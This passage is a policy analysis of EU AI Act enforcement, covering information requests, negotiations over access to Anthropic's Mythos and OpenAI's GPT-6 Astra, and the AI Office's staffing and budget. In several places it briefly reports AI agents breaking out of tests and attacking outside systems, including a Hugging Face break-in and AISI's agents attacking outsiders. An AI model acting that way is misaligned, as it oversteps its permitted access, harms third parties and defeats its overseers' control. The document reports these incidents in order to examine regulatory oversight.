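By 6 December, the Commission had not publicly announced a formal evaluation of a model, an order to reduce a risk, a restriction or a fine under these rules. More than three months after sending the August requests, it had not announced any results from them either. It may have settled some of those cases without an announcement, for example if a company published its missing training summary.

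Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. Proceedings on that basis would test the Commission's life-cycle reading of the Act, and the companies would have good reason to contest that reading. The Commission would have a stronger case if it started with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, rather than the unreleased prototype.

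### Whether requests are enough

In an open letter to EU leaders, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask the Commission to follow its information requests by using its other powers, starting with evaluations. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the appeal. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including how much computation a company used and how its models performed in evaluations.

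Anthropic's experience supports this argument, because the company's own further tests in September showed that its first explanation of its incidents was wrong. If the Commission had sent its questions in August, Anthropic could have given an honest but incorrect answer. The threat of a fine discourages companies from lying or being careless, but it cannot make them understand their own models. That requires testing the models, which the Commission can do under Article 92.

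The European Commission started gently because it prefers to talk to providers before using its formal powers. A company that expects a discussion may admit to problems that the regulator would not have thought to ask about, instead of leaving the answers to its lawyers as it would if it expected a fine. A written record of questions and answers would also help the Commission defend a later decision in court.

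The AI Office can check the replies against other sources. When enforcement began, the European Commission announced a confidential tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers and a separate channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. The AI Office can also compare OpenAI's answers with Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack and with the outside investigators' report. It has fewer ways to check an incident that only the developer has seen.

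Starting with information requests was reasonable in August, when the AI Office had only just received its powers and some providers had not answered informal questions. Stopping at requests is harder to justify with OpenAI and Anthropic, because the Commission has already found their voluntary disclosures inadequate. Instead of sending another questionnaire or imposing a fine, the Commission could evaluate a model that either company sells in the EU and check whether the changes described in the replies work.

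## Access to Claude Mythos and the capacity of the AI Office

To evaluate a model, the AI Office needs access to it and staff who can test it. The Office had trouble with both in 2026, most visibly over Claude Mythos.

In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security weaknesses. Because attackers would want the same abilities, the company gave the model only to selected organisations. This programme, Project Glasswing, aimed to secure critical software before comparable models became widely available. The first partners were mainly American and included government agencies, companies and several banks, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic also let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model, but at first it did not let any EU body do so.

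### Five months of negotiation

The Commission wanted Anthropic to give the EU access to Mythos, and members of the European Parliament pressed for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. In May, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

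The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told the committee on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos. She added that her office had analysed the model and found significant capabilities. Because the office had no access, its analysis must have relied mostly on what Anthropic and its partners had said.

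Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said at the same hearing that the lack of access was no "doomsday", since companies were already using less sophisticated models to patch weaknesses. This is a fair point about defence, because an organisation that neglects its updates would gain little from Mythos, but a regulator cannot find out how dangerous Mythos is by testing a weaker model.

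On 11 May the Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not discussed access, as Landauro reported for Reuters. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that officials then planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to request it. By 1 June Anthropic had told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). If Regnier's account was right, Anthropic agreed soon after a direct request, and the Commission may have caused part of the delay itself.

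ENISA still had to wait more than three months. The two sides first had to settle how the agency would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. They were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems, according to a Financial Times report cited by Heise. Limits on that access mattered because an agency that uses a model to search its own network for weaknesses may reveal them to the company that runs the model.

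During these talks, the US government restricted access to Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called this a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. Euronews (2026) reported that the US had lifted the controls by early July.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews had reported in July that ENISA already had restricted access to Mythos. Euronews may have counted the June agreement as access, or ENISA may have received the earlier Preview by then.

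ENISA still had no access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Neither the Commission nor Anthropic said which safeguards were active on the version ENISA was testing, although safeguards can change the results considerably. As of early December, Regnier's September statement still appeared to be the latest public statement on the matter.

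### OpenAI's offer

In May George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the Commission and the member states offering access to a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in cyber defences. He said the aim was to help protect European institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure. Regnier publicly contrasted the offer with Anthropic's position.

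OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous. It could present itself as the more helpful supplier while Anthropic was under pressure, and a month earlier the Commission had said that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which brings stricter supervision. But the offer did give ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, whereas ENISA could not test a version of Mythos until five months after Anthropic announced it.

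Anthropic's caution is defensible on safety grounds, since every additional user of a powerful hacking tool is another possible source of a leak. It is harder to explain why the British institute, AISI, could test Mythos so much earlier than any EU body, though its experience of testing unreleased models may be part of the reason.

ENISA got both models by agreement with the companies, not through the Commission's power to examine models under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web attributed that power to Article 55, and it overstated the Act's role when it described ENISA's tests as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create. Osborne's offer and Project Glasswing were also meant for defence, to find security flaws in European systems, whereas a supervisor has to find out whether a company's safeguards work and whether its agents stay inside their limits.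 ENISA's findings could help with that if it shares them with the AI Office.

The AI Office's own access is less well documented. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. In its September announcement, the Commission mentioned only ENISA.

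### What the Commission could compel

In the spring the Commission could only request access to Mythos. Regnier said in May that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

Since August the Commission has been able to demand access for an evaluation and to fine a provider that refuses. Article 101 limits the fine for refusal to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for other breaches, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the limit as 1%. The Commission is not publicly known to have used this power on Mythos or any other model.

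Whether the Commission can demand access to a model that is not sold in the EU is less certain. On the market-based reading of the Act, it cannot. Sioli seemed to lean towards that reading in CSIS's *Inside Europe’s AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), where she said the EU does not regulate research and development. The Commission's life-cycle reading would apply the Act more broadly, but no court has tested it.

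The AI Office's case for access is easier to make for Mythos than for the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, because Anthropic has supplied Mythos to outside organisations. Under the Act, a model is placed on the market when it is first supplied commercially in the EU, even if it isn't released to everyone. If one European bank received Mythos 5 on commercial terms, the AI Office could probably demand access too. In May, Sioli linked Anthropic's commitments under the Code of Practice to a release to the general public, which is a stricter condition than the Act's.

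The AI Act is harder to apply to the Preview if every early partner was outside the EU. The Commission could then rely on its guidelines' broad definition of a model, but only if Anthropic sells a model in Europe that it built from the same pre-training run.

The Commission might also argue that giving the model to ENISA placed it on the EU market. This argument would be weak, because a test by a public agency is not obviously a commercial activity. It could also discourage companies from granting voluntary access, since doing so would bring their models under the Act.

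A clear legal right would not settle a conflict with Washington. If the US government barred foreigners from a model again, Anthropic would have to choose between a European fine and breaking American law, and it would almost certainly accept the fine. The think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had been waiting its turn for access to Mythos, and that the June shutdown had shown that the US could end even the prospect of access overnight. It wants the AI Office to be able to evaluate hacking capabilities itself, without relying on developers' word. That is good advice for models the office can obtain, but its own testers would have had no access in June either.

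The European Commission's main answer on access is a "European Blueprint", announced in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) of 7 July and due by the end of the year. The blueprint is meant to set out which European organisations should get access to models with advanced hacking capabilities and under what security conditions, and what the EU should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission did not appear to have published it by early December.

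The Blueprint will create no new obligations for providers, and the action plan has no legal force, as The Record pointed out. It could save months of negotiation with a willing company, but the Commission would have to use the AI Act if a company refused to cooperate.

### The people who would do the testing

In autumn 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Act*. Many of the staff do not work on supervision. Sioli told CSIS that at least three or four of the office's six units work on innovation policy and research funding.

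Two units matter most for the rules on general-purpose models. One handles regulation and compliance. The other, the safety unit, examines how risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control are managed in the most advanced models. Together they had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. About half worked in the safety unit.

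| Staff | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, total | More than 125 | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |
| AI Office, compliance and safety units | 71 | August 2026 | Politis |
| AI Office, safety unit only | 36 | July 2026 | The Next Web |
| UK AISI, total | About 250 | August 2025 | Transformer |
| UK AISI, technical staff | About 90 | August 2025 | Transformer |

The British figures are about a year older than those for the two EU units, so the gap may have changed. AISI researches and tests models, while the AI Office must also answer companies' questions, write guidance and prepare cases that could end up in court. This makes the EU's numbers look worse, because the AI Office has more legal work and fewer people. But a larger staff does not guarantee safe testing, since AISI's agents attacked outsiders during its July test of Mythos 5.

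The funding gap is similar. AISI started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer. The comparison is rough because AISI's figure is a starting sum from 2023 and the AI Office's may cover a different period.

The office's workload has also grown because it now supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. It may therefore have to divide its attention between a complaint about a chatbot's labelling and an investigation into agents that broke out of a test.

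### Pay, passports and slow hiring

Recent AI Office vacancies offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, and EU staff pay little tax. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but cannot compete in AI. Technical staff at the leading companies can earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave little room to negotiate, whereas AISI can pay more than the usual civil-service rates.

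AI Office staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office faces informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. The citizenship rule may hurt recruitment as much as the pay does, because few Europeans have the necessary expertise and many of those who do have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

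Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for Lead Scientific Adviser closed in December 2024, but in autumn 2025 the AI Office had still not filled the post and had no head of its safety unit. At least two of its employees moved to AISI that year.

The office has nonetheless attracted some strong people, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. Some specialists will evidently accept lower pay to work for a regulator, so faster hiring could help even if salaries stay the same.

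### Complaints about pace and resources

Axel Voss, the German ally of von der Leyen who criticised the pace of enforcement in the autumn, had long argued that the AI Office was too small. In December 2024 he said the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. In May 2026 he, Brando Benifei and three other MEPs wrote to the Commission that the office's resourcing "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks". LaCasse cites a Politico report that some of the office's own officials considered it understaffed and too low in the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

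The Commission can defend its pace by pointing to its record under the Digital Services Act. The duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year, according to Christoph. If it opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic around the turn of the year, as Bloomberg's sources expect, it will have moved at a similar speed. But the team for online platforms was larger and could draw on years of competition cases. AI models also change faster than social networks, so a two-year investigation might end with a decision about a model that nobody uses any more.

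Benifei complains about a lack of political will as well as a lack of staff. After the Hugging Face break-in he said that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". That may be true of the Parliament, but Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before the incident became public. His remark is therefore better evidence of how little the Commission shares with MEPs than of what the Commission knew.

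The November open letter to EU leaders goes beyond staffing and complains that the hardest duties rest on companies' own declarations. This accurately describes how the system works day to day. A company estimates its own training computation, tests its own model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and judges whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Commission can challenge each of these steps, but only if it has some way of knowing the company got it wrong.

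The letter wants the EU to verify both evaluation results and computation, and evaluation results are easier to check. With access to the model, even a small team could rerun a sample of a company's evaluations and see whether the results match. Checking the computation would require training records or data from the computing centre. If Anthropic's chief architect is right that people tend to overestimate the company's figures, outsiders are poor at guessing it. The AI Office should therefore start with evaluations, which are also more direct evidence of what a model can do.

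The letter's account of the danger goes slightly beyond the public evidence. It says that capable systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents, but the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected. Pour Demain, one of the three non-profits behind the letter, also has a stake in the debate, having already recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Neither point weakens the argument about self-declarations. According to Uuk, the letter also calls for the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

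### New posts and outside experts

The Commission maintains that it already has what it needs to enforce the rules, but it is adding people. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on 31 July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies, suggesting that they were about to start work. According to Politis's more detailed account, the Commission had only advertised contract posts and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. Uuk reports that the New York Times still counted only about 40 people in the safety unit in late September, which supports Politis's account.

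If the Commission fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people. That would be an increase of more than half, but far below the 200 that Voss wanted even before any break-ins by agents.

The European Commission also points to its outside scientists. The Scientific Panel's 60 members outnumber the safety unit, and some come from countries whose citizens the AI Office cannot employ, but they advise only part-time. Although Alessandro Abate, now the Lead Scientific Adviser, works on model testing and evaluation, the Commission has also assigned him innovation and AI adoption. These experts can tell the office which tests to run and whether a company's methods are sound, but they cannot replace full-time engineers who build test environments and run models in them for weeks.

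The planned EU evaluation capacity could fill more of that gap. The Commission says most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The action plan promises a call for a European body that would evaluate models' capabilities and safeguards, cover at least cybersecurity, and warn of new risks early. The target date is 2027.

This body would support the AI Office and give providers a European evaluator to help them comply with the Act. Combining the two roles is practical because they require the same skills and there are too few specialists to staff two bodies. But an evaluator that depends on companies for work may hesitate to give a regulator bad news about them. The Commission should choose and pay for the tests it relies on.

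A separate testing platform, due by the end of 2026, will do little for enforcement. The Commission says it is not for checking compliance with the AI Act. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to run it so that public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can try out AI for defending their systems. Participants must arrange their own access to the models and pay their own costs.

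Until 2027, the AI Office will have to do most of its testing with roughly the staff it had in August. It can still appoint independent experts under Article 92. A unit of about 40 people could also manage one well-chosen evaluation.
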